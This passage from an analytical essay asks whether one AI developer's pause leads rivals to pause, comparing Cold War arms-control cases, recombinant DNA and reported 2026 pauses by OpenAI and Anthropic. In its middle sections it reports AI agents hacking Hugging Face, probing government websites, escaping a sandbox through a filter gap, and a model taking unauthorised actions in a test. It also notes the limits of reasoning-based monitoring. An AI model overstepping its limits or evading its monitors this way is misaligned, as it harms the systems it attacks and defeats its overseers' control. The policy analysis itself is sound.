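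Shulman opposes NATO destroying its whole nuclear arsenal immediately, since Russia and China could then blackmail its members, but he thinks unilateral cuts that leave a deterrent can be an excellent gesture of good faith. Nixon's decision also left the nuclear deterrent in place. A company that stops developing its most advanced AI gives up much more, because it has no other product that would do the same job.

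An agreement followed quickly. The Soviet Union had insisted on treating chemical and biological weapons together, but dropped this demand in 1971. Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspection system.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its own programme. From 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of officially civilian laboratories and factories. Across the whole programme, tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, and some tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only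 after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992.

Ken Alibek, who became one of the programme's senior managers, wrote in his 1999 book *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed the Americans had merely hidden their work better. American intelligence may have strengthened this suspicion, because it fed the Soviets false information about American weapons research during the same period.

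The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and nothing suggests that it would have built fewer if the Americans had kept theirs. The case is therefore a weaker example than it first appears of a careful party stepping aside and a worse one taking over. In the terms of the earlier risk comparison, *q* and *k* were about equal, so the American renunciation removed one source of danger without adding much to the other. It also helped to produce a treaty that more than 180 countries have since joined. But the treaty did not stop the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most, and for nearly two decades nobody outside the country could prove that it was violating the treaty.

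### Soviet nuclear tests, 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, stopped nuclear testing on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He said the halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. This was a much more direct invitation than Nixon's. The halt also set back Soviet weapons designers, who had to interrupt their work while American designers continued theirs.

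President Reagan declined to join the Soviet halt in nuclear testing. His officials said that the Soviet Union had hurried through a series of tests before stopping, that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable, and that it could not properly verify a ban. Gorbachev nevertheless extended the halt several times. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the halt, which ended after nearly 19 months when the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987.

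Larks suggests imagining how good it would be if China credibly paused AI alone, then asking how many of the same benefits would follow from an American pause. One possible benefit is that the other country would have less reason to hurry and might pause as well. The American government was in almost exactly that position in 1985, when the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing alone, and it chose to keep testing. Soviet progress was only one of its reasons to test, since it was also trying out designs for missile defence.

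The halt did help answer one American objection. In the summer of 1986 the Soviet government let American seismologists, working with a private environmental group, set up instruments near its main test site in Kazakhstan. In August the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests, but Congress dropped the measure before a summit that October. By 1988 the two governments were measuring each other's explosions on site.

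Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests again in October 1991, and this time other countries stopped too. France stopped testing in April 1992. The United States stopped after a test that September, and Congress imposed a moratorium in October. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996. The main difference from the earlier halt was that the Cold War had ended, so American politicians had much less reason to want new weapons. The earlier halt had made a ban easier to verify, but there is no way to tell how much it contributed to the later halt.

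An earlier Soviet halt had also worked only for a time. The Soviet Union stopped testing alone in March 1958, but the United States and Britain continued large series of tests, and the Soviet Union started again that autumn. All three then stopped in November. This joint halt lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The following month it exploded the largest bomb in history. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists 1958 among the moratoriums that governments later turned into law, in this case through the partial test ban of 1963. The essay is correct about the outcome but omits the collapse of the joint halt in 1961.

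### Recombinant DNA, 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists warned him that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and he put off the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to join them in halting two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Two of the signers, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had developed the leading technique and were among the scientists best placed to do the experiments they were giving up.

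As far as anyone knows, other laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The American government issued guidelines based on this approach in June 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the experiments proved safer than people had feared.

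The moratorium was easier to achieve than stopping an arms race because it covered only a few experiments, everyone expected it to be short, and most of the laboratories depended on the same public funders. Above all, scientists compete to publish, so anyone who broke the moratorium in secret could not have claimed credit without admitting it. An AI company, by contrast, can use a secret advance to build its next model without telling anybody how.

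Commercial competition soon tested the rules that replaced the moratorium. By 1977 several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria, and one at the University of California, San Francisco, used DNA that the government had not yet approved for this use. A Harvard team had to take its experiments to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, built the insulin genes chemically, a method the rules treated less strictly, and was the first to succeed, in 1978.

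The Soviet government was a less visible competitor. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar meeting, but their government had already begun expanding its weapons programme, partly because a leading biologist, Yuri Ovchinnikov, had persuaded it that the new genetics could produce better weapons. The moratorium worked among scientists who published their results, but nobody at Asilomar knew how much work it did not cover.

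### OpenAI's pause of August 2026

OpenAI's first pause had two causes. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was about to finish. It therefore slowed Astra's development and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

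OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra. Smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research computers from the internet and extend its monitoring. It expected the monitoring to add about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

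OpenAI's two-week pause was mostly maintenance on its own systems. The company described the pause in the past tense and asked nothing of its rivals, so it does not seem to have been trying to get them to join. It also had its own reasons to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that several senior safety staff had already left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

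In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, technology writer M. G. Siegler (2026) compares the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake. But Siegler also points out that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down, so OpenAI's pause was more like a pit stop, in which one driver stops for repairs and the others drive on.

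Anthropic appeared to follow. On 14 August it had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Around the start of September it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents it had reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test.

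Anthropic probably did not pause in response to OpenAI's announcement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported Anthropic's disclosure on 2 September, 15 days after OpenAI's. If Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks, it must have begun before OpenAI's announcement. Each company had a frightening incident in July and paused to deal with it.

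Some people in the industry instead credited the pauses to the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which both companies had endorsed. Nolan quotes a popular commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who called the pauses a possible success for the letter but wanted the next pause to come before an accident.

The two companies ended up with similar safeguards. OpenAI's new monitoring alerts staff to suspicious behaviour within 30 minutes, and staff must pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 that it was a false alarm. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts and alerts a person. Both also asked METR, an independent evaluator, to review their incidents. One company may have imitated the other, or both may have found the same solutions to the same problem. The safeguards have limits. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)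 notes that OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on a model's written reasoning, which does not always reveal the model's real goals.

OpenAI lost little ground by pausing. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it confirmed that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It released the model within days anyway, with extra safeguards. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September so many people were using Astra that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Astra also took first place on Epoch AI's index. No other developer took OpenAI's place in this case, because OpenAI finished the model itself.

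### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

The next halt was broader. On 20 September an OpenAI agent was practising web searches in a closed system with only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter that handles internet addresses, reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not get out and that its monitoring would catch any escape, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the affected run, then all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models.

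News reports were confusing about why OpenAI halted training. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) links the halt to incidents from the summer, when OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions on American government websites. OpenAI disclosed those incidents on 25 September, a few hours before it announced the halt. But in its own report, OpenAI attributes the halt to the escape of 20 September.

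OpenAI's pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to its later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) was not published until 24 October. A rival that relied on the news could have believed for three weeks that OpenAI was still paused.

OpenAI's condition for resuming concerned only its own safeguards, and it expected to have to "hit pause" again. It did not offer to extend the pause if others joined. According to Siddiqui, Altman had told employees earlier that month that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, but that the companies might struggle to agree. The American government did not follow OpenAI's example either. President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes" while it was ahead of China.

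No rival seems to have announced a matching halt. Google's rise on Epoch AI's index that autumn is weak evidence of how it reacted, because it must have begun training those models well before 20 September. The pause was also too short to have a clear effect on OpenAI's own position.

Anthropic came closest to following OpenAI when it delayed its next model two months later. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one prompted the delay, so it was the kind of pause before an accident that the commentator had asked for. OpenAI's pauses may have made the delay easier by showing that a company could stop briefly and keep its place. But Amodei had already called for slower progress in September, writing that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since the summer, so he had a reason to slow down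 whatever OpenAI did.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | How long the restraint lasted | What rivals did | What rivals built | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Truman rejected it | The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb | A hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the American one | None |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Permanent | The Soviet Union signed a ban and secretly expanded its programme | A large arsenal, including smallpox | 1972 convention, without inspections |
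| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985–87 | Nearly 19 months | The United States kept testing | Weapons based on more than 20 further tests | None at the time; a joint halt from 1992 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | About seven months | Other laboratories complied | Nothing known that broke the halt | Safety rules in 1975 and 1976 |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Anthropic also paused, probably for its own reasons | Nothing that took OpenAI's place | None |
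| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | No matching halt; Anthropic delayed a model in November | Comparable models that were already under way | None |

Among these cases, whether others followed seems to have depended more on their own view of the danger than on how much the leader gave up. Gorbachev gave up 19 months of testing and persuaded nobody at the time. The Reagan administration thought that stopping its own tests was more dangerous than continuing them. Berg and his colleagues gave up a few experiments for seven months, and almost everybody joined them. Biologists who read Berg's letter could catch the same infections as he could, and many already shared his worries. In the public-bad experiments, however, followers responded more when the leader visibly gave something up.

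In the discussion of Sharpe's essay, Matthew Barnett argues that AI companies race mainly because they disagree about how large the risk is and how much growth is worth. An unsafe system could kill the people who built it, so they cannot push the harm onto others as a polluting factory can. If he is right, a pause will spread only by changing rivals' estimates of the danger. But a company can still win billions by being first while sharing the risk with everyone, so disagreement is probably only part of why they race.

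### Why the cases are a biased sample

Technologies that nobody pursued leave historians far less to study than those that somebody built. Historians know about the hydrogen bomb debate because the bomb was built. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard described a hydrogen bomb wrapped in cobalt, which could spread deadly fallout over a huge area for years. No country is known to have built one, and there was no race, treaty or famous defector to write about. It is also unclear whether governments held back out of conscience or simply had no use for such a weapon.

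Suppose one party's restraint held for ten technologies and failed for ten others. If historians notice eight of the failures but only two of the successes, restraint will appear to fail 80% of the time, although it failed only half the time. The four historical cases are too few to correct for this, and people chose them because they were dramatic.

Other biases make restraint look better than it was. If Pasechnik and other defectors had not exposed the Soviet programme, the American renunciation of biological weapons might still look like a complete success. Other programmes may remain hidden. States also tend to give up the weapons they value least, so Nixon's decision is a poor guide to what would happen if a country gave up a technology its economy or security depended on.

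The usual ways of sorting the cases can add to the problem. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides moratoriums into those that were quickly lifted, such as the one on recombinant DNA, and those that became lasting bans, such as the ones on human cloning. The Soviet halt of 1985 fits neither group, because the Soviet Union ended it after the United States refused to join. Leaving out such cases makes a pause look more likely to spread than it is. The essay does give a useful example of a pause that grew. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Germany suspended the use of some nuclear power stations for three months, then decided to close them all. Germany did this alone, but unlike a developer that holds back from building advanced AI, it had little reason to fear that its neighbours would build something more dangerous instead.

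### How AI differs

AI is worth far more money than the technologies in the four historical cases were when people held back. Nobody could sell hydrogen bombs or plague to the public, and the recombinant DNA moratorium ended before Genentech was founded. Within weeks of its August pause, OpenAI had more customers for Astra than it could serve. A company that stops therefore loses income to its rivals.

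AI rivals can also catch up faster. The Soviet Union took three years to match the American hydrogen bomb, which would have left the United States time to see whether restraint was working and to change course. An AI company with a lead of about a week would have little time to persuade a rival before losing that lead, though it would also find out quickly if the rival was not going to hold back.

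A pause does not stop AI from getting cheaper to build, whereas the materials for a nuclear weapon cost about as much after the Soviet moratorium as before it. According to the essay on indefinite pauses, written around the time of GPT-4, the price of computing halves every two to three years, and the amount of computing needed to reach a given result in image recognition halves about every nine months. If both trends held for AI in general, the cost of building a given system would fall by about 85% in 19 months, the length of the Soviet moratorium. More developers could then afford to build it. A company that had paused could also make a sudden jump when it resumed, because it would have better chips and methods. A halt by all the leading companies might slow the improvement in methods, but one company's pause would do little to slow either trend.

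AI development is also hard to observe. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from another continent, so the United States knew that Gorbachev had stopped testing. A training run takes place inside a data centre that may also be doing many other things, so an outsider cannot easily tell what the computers are being used for. In this respect AI is closer to biological weapons, which the Soviet Union made in buildings that looked like ordinary drug factories. Anthropic's summer pause became public only when the company chose to announce it.

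Companies can make their restraint easier to check. According to Amodei, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have nearly the same access as its employees, without waiting for other companies to do the same. They could confirm that a training run had stopped, much as the American seismologists in Kazakhstan could confirm that no nuclear tests were taking place. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable ones. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses were neither, so a rival willing to follow would have had only their word that they had stopped.

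## How does a joint agreement differ from restraint by one party?

A joint agreement can set the length of a pause and let members inspect one another, so rivals do not have to rely on a company's word that it has stopped. It also restrains several developers at once, including those that might have taken the place of a company that stopped alone, and can impose heavy penalties for cheating. But members spend months or years negotiating, let outsiders into their data centres and give considerable power to whoever enforces the terms.

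### What an agreement adds

In this example, each of the seven companies near the frontier in the spring of 2026 again has an even chance of building a particular system within a year, independently of the others.

| Who holds back | Chance that somebody builds the system |
|---|---|
| One company | 98% |
| The four American companies | 88% |
| Six of the seven | 50% |
| All seven, each with a 5% chance of cheating | 16% |

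The first few developers to join an agreement change little, because one developer outside it is enough to advance the frontier. For the same reason, one member that breaks the agreement can undo it even if all the others comply.

An agreement also gives each member a reason to believe that the others have stopped, which is sometimes all they need to stop too. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, gives a two-country example in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). In the example, superintelligence brings a 50% chance of extinction if country A builds it first, 60% if country B does, and 10% if both go slowly. If B is rushing, A has a strong reason to rush too. If B is going slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk.

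A would have to strongly prefer its own leadership to B's to rush anyway. Let extinction be worth 0 to A, a world led by A be worth 1 and a world led by B be worth *v*, and suppose going slowly leads to something halfway between a world led by A and one led by B. Rushing alone is worth 0.5, and joint restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2. Joint restraint is better for A whenever *v* is above 0.11, so a government could consider a world led by its rival only an eighth as good as one it led itself and still want to keep the agreement.

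Carlsmith adds that pessimism can be self-fulfilling in such a game, because a country that assumes its rival will cheat has a reason to cheat first. He also says the example doesn't fit a government that doesn't believe in the danger. That government will rush whatever others do, and won't even prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race. Inspections won't help, because proof that others are slowing down gives it no reason to do the same. Other countries would have to persuade it that the danger is real, pay it or threaten it.

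Penalties matter most if the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. In the version at the start, racing is worth one point more than holding back whatever the other side does, so the expected penalty for cheating must exceed one point. A penalty of 1.2 points is enough if inspectors catch nine cheats in ten, but if they catch one in four, it must exceed four points, the most a cheat could win.

### How inspectors could check a pause

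Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Carlsmith thinks this supply chain gives significant leverage to anyone who wants to restrain AI development.

Inspectors would probably start by counting the AI chips in each data centre and comparing the totals with manufacturers' records of who bought the chips. Satellite images and electricity use can reveal large undeclared sites. China now makes its own AI chips, so inspectors would need its factories' records too.

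They would then have to find out what the chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on. The chips' owner would hand over a log of its training runs. Inspectors would pick some fingerprints at random and repeat short stretches of the logged training to check that it produces the fingerprinted weights. If a fingerprint matched no run in the log, inspectors would know that the chip had been used for secret training.

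A party that cheats on a joint agreement can hide a small training run more easily than a large one. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice reaches perhaps 40% of that. At this speed, a run as large as Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 would occupy about 1,700 chips for 100 days and use about 2.4 megawatts, which one ordinary building could supply. The estimate for GPT-5 is eleven times as high. A run that size would need about 18,500 chips and 26 megawatts, as much electricity as 20,000 American homes use, and would be much harder to conceal. Yet the two models scored within two points of each other. As training methods improve, inspectors have to find smaller and smaller runs.

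Some work would escape a joint agreement's checks altogether. Researchers can discover a better training method using a few chips, and a thief who copies a model's weights doesn't need a training run. Reinforcement learning and AI agents that carry out AI research are also hard to distinguish from ordinary business, because in both cases the model spends most of its time generating answers, just as it does for paying customers.

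How much a pause delays AI progress depends on what it limits. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the rest of its research continues, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. He expects a longer delay from Amodei's proposal that companies wait before using a new model to develop the next one. If the wait lasted 60 to 90 days, started in January 2027 and covered every improvement, he estimates it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. On these estimates, pausing only large pretraining runs achieves very little, even though they are the easiest part of AI development to see from outside.

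Under Amodei's September plan, every frontier company would host embedded evaluators who check whether it keeps its commitments. He compares them with the regulators who work inside some banks. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman said OpenAI would adopt the idea too.

An evaluator who reads research plans can notice things a satellite can't, but rivals have to trust the evaluator. Amodei suggested METR, and Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that sceptics point to METR's financial and personal ties with Anthropic. Many safety organisations employ former staff of the companies they assess or use those companies' models for free. Evaluators from a rival country would face a harder problem, since no government is likely to give foreigners an employee's access to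 a project it considers vital to its defence.

### When one country cuts pollution

Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy for decades. A country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions pays the cost itself, while everybody shares the benefit. Part of that benefit is lost because emissions rise elsewhere. Some factories move abroad, and because the country buys less oil and coal, prices for these fuels fall and other countries burn more.

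Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion pooled 25 studies of carbon leakage in 2014. When a group of countries acted without taxing imports, typically between 5% and 25% of its emissions cut reappeared elsewhere, with an average of 14%, so most of the cut remained. A single AI company can't expect its restraint to be as effective, because the climate responds to total emissions, while the frontier depends on the most advanced developer. Once a rival catches up, it can undo almost all the effect of one company's restraint. Pollution is a closer comparison for dangers that each system adds to separately, such as misuse, because having one fewer system still reduces them.

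Countries can reduce leakage by taxing imports from places with weaker rules, as the European Union began to do for carbon in 2026. In AI, the equivalent would be for countries that slow down to block models from countries that don't. Olson expects many American businesses to resist this, because they use Chinese open-weight models to save money. Customs checks also can't stop these models, because anybody can download them.

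When one country cuts emissions, others may emit more even if no factory moves and no price changes. The economist Michael Hoel analysed this in *Global environmental problems* (1991). If damage rises faster than emissions, one country's cut makes the next tonne less harmful, so its neighbour has reason to emit more. Suppose each of two countries gains 10*e* − *e*²/2 from emitting *e* units and loses *E*²/4 from their combined total *E*. If both act selfishly, each emits 5. If one cuts to 4, the other's best choice rises to 5.33, offsetting a third of the cut. If the damage were simply proportional to the total, the neighbour would not react. An AI developer could similarly speed up if a competitor's restraint made it seem safe enough to do so.

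Hoel's more surprising result is that cutting early can weaken the deal that countries later negotiate. In a simplified example, two countries, A and B, can each cut up to 10 units. Each unit cut costs the country making it 1.5 and benefits each country by 1, so neither wants to cut alone. They bargain without paying each other, and choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get if the talks failed. Before the talks, A makes some cuts that it can't reverse.

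| A's early cut | A's cut under the deal | B's cut under the deal | Total with a deal | Total if talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If A cuts back before the two parties reach an agreement, B benefits whether or not it signs one. B then has less to fear if talks fail, and A has less left to offer, so B can insist on doing less. If A has already cut everything, B has no reason to negotiate.

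An early cut is still worthwhile if the talks will probably fail. In this example, cutting 4 units early increases the expected total as long as the chance of a deal is below 62%, assuming the early cut does not affect that chance. The cut may make a deal more likely if it convinces B that A is serious. Lifland hopes an American pause would have this effect on China.

The result also depends on three features of the example. First, A can't undo its early cut. Second, the countries can't pay each other. If they could, both would cut the full 10, and A's early cut would only cost it money. Third, A runs out of things to cut. If it still had plenty of cheap cuts, the deal could shift work from B to A without lowering the total cut, and might even raise it.

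All three could apply to a company that closes its AI laboratory for good. The 1972 convention on biological weapons may be an example involving states, since the United States had little left to trade for inspections after Nixon renounced these weapons. But the Soviet Union also resisted intrusive inspections in other negotiations of the period, so it might have refused them anyway.

### Promises that depend on others

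A developer can keep its bargaining position by promising to stop only if others do. Anthropic came close to making such a promise in June 2026, four months after it dropped its promise to pause alone. It called for a way to slow or pause development if AI systems begin improving themselves faster than society can manage, and said it expected to slow or pause its own work if others verifiably did so. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports that the company warned that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers carried on.

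"Expects to" is weaker than "will", and much depends on how Anthropic reads the condition. It could apply to every company near the frontier or only the American ones, and it could require a halt in training or only in releases. OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models that September, but only for 11 days and without letting outsiders verify the halt, so Anthropic could reasonably say that nobody had met the condition.

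Two climate promises show how much the wording of a condition matters. The Kyoto Protocol was to take effect once at least 55 countries had ratified it, including rich countries responsible for 55% of the rich world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Anyone could check whether these conditions had been met, and the treaty came into force in 2005, soon after Russia's ratification satisfied them. In 2007 the European Union promised to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It was unclear exactly what counted as comparable, and the EU never adopted the higher target.

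A promise to pause if rivals do requires less of a company than a pause regardless of what they do, but Irving disputes that it is easier to get. To keep the conditional promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and how they would respond, and he argues that companies don't usually act on such evidence. For an unconditional pause, managers only have to decide about their own work.

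Irving's point applies most strongly to getting a company to keep a promise to stop if another company does. Getting it to make the promise may still be easy, because its managers doubt they will ever have to act on it. Two companies can each sincerely make this promise and both keep training for years.

A conditional promise may also carry a legal risk that a plain pause avoids. American regulators can act against a company that merely invites a competitor to collude. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission accused the truck rental company U-Haul of doing this, partly through remarks its chief executive made on a call with investors. That case was about prices, and a court might well be more lenient toward an offer to delay dangerous technology. But a company's lawyers would probably prefer that it announce a pause without asking anything of its rivals.

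### Irving's reversible pause

In Irving's alternative, one company goes first without giving up its place. It announces that it has stopped capability research, which could mean only its frontier training runs or also the smaller experiments meant to make future models more capable.

The company defines the pause for itself, based on how it already divides its work and teams. Irving thinks this is much easier than writing a definition to fit every company, and disrupts less of the company's other work. The company also says it wants to work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition over time and make it fit better with what they do. It moves the affected staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

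A temporary pause that ends if the rival refuses to join avoids the weakness that Hoel identified, because refusing makes the rival lose the benefit of the pause. It also requires no negotiation. As a rough calculation, suppose a company stops for six weeks, with a 10% chance that this starts a joint pause lasting a year. The expected gain is about five weeks of joint pause, and the company loses at most six weeks of progress. If the chance is 1%, the expected gain is about half a week.

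The exit protects the company, but it also lets rivals wait out the pause. A competitor that wants to race no matter what will carry on until the six weeks are over. One that would rather stop together may join, but it needs a way to verify that the pause is real. Irving's plan therefore works best when competitors prefer to stop if others do (an assurance game) and inspectors are already in place. Anthropic's winter delay was similar in that the company chose its own terms and moved staff to alignment, but it tied the end of the delay to its own progress on safety rather than to what others did.

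| Form of restraint | What starts it | What happens if nobody else stops |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent halt | The developer's own decision | The developer has left the race |
| Reversible pause | The developer's own decision | It resumes, some weeks behind |
| Conditional commitment | Proof that named others have stopped | It never stops |
| Agreement | The members' signatures | The agreement fails or never takes effect |

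### From an open letter to a White House accord

The American industry has talked about collective restraint more than it has practised it. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, asked the American government to help develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to pause. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

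John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Such knowledge is useful in an assurance game, where a developer that privately wants to slow down may keep racing because it doesn't know its rivals want the same. Schulman also wanted companies to begin designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that the effort would work only if it was international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

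Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed the evaluators, which Anthropic accepted without waiting for anyone else. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not propose halting training. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

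He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, although in 2023 he had seen little point in a pause. He compared studying the alignment of the models of that time to learning human psychology from bacteria. Nora Belrose made a related objection in *AI pause will likely backfire*, that alignment research may be unable to flourish while capability research is on hold. She wrote that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers mostly did theory and argued about philosophy. Her objection applies more to a joint pause than to a lone one, since researchers can still study a rival's new models when only one company stops. Amodei answers that researchers have not yet had time to learn all they can from today's models.

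Other leaders backed him within hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. They endorsed the aim but had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant. The following Monday, share prices around the world dipped as investors considered the economic effects of a slowdown.

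The American government preferred to let the companies supervise themselves. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). It also refers vaguely to future laws. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

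Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. It is therefore not collective restraint in the sense used here. No Chinese company signed it. In November Amodei proposed turning some of the same ideas into law, with compulsory risk assessments, testing and evaluators, as well as limits on the pace of development. The government could also block a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally. Such a law would bind every American developer at once, whether or not they trusted each other. Carlsmith is more hopeful about such domestic rules than about treaties, because states already have the power to enforce their own laws. He thinks it is reasonable to ask AI companies for safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight.

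### Talks with China

Amodei admits that if domestic rules slow American companies by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China.

People often confuse a joint agreement with stopping alone. Scott Alexander satirizes this confusion in the dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. One speaker proposes that the United States and China both stop training new models, and the other keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused. The first speaker would rather discuss two better objections, that China might refuse to sign or might sign and secretly cheat.

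The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, and in September 2026 they agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that, according to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in November that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has published anything that limits what its companies may train.

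Amodei thinks the easiest agreement to reach would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He expects agreement on testing models for dangerous abilities before release to be harder, and agreement on a speed limit for self-improving AI to be harder still. He argues that a country gives up little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast, and compares this with the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. Verification would matter more for a speed limit than it did for those treaties, because a hidden project to build self-improving AI might overtake everyone who kept to the limit, while a few hidden missiles would not have overcome a large deterrent.

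Formal treaties also take years, while a single company can pause within a week. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a nuclear test ban in 1958 and signed a partial one in 1963. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has thorough inspections, took more than a decade to negotiate and came into force only in 1997. If Amodei's warning about the next 6 to 12 months is even roughly right, a treaty that took this long would come too late for the systems that worry him most.

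### The charge that a joint pause is a cartel

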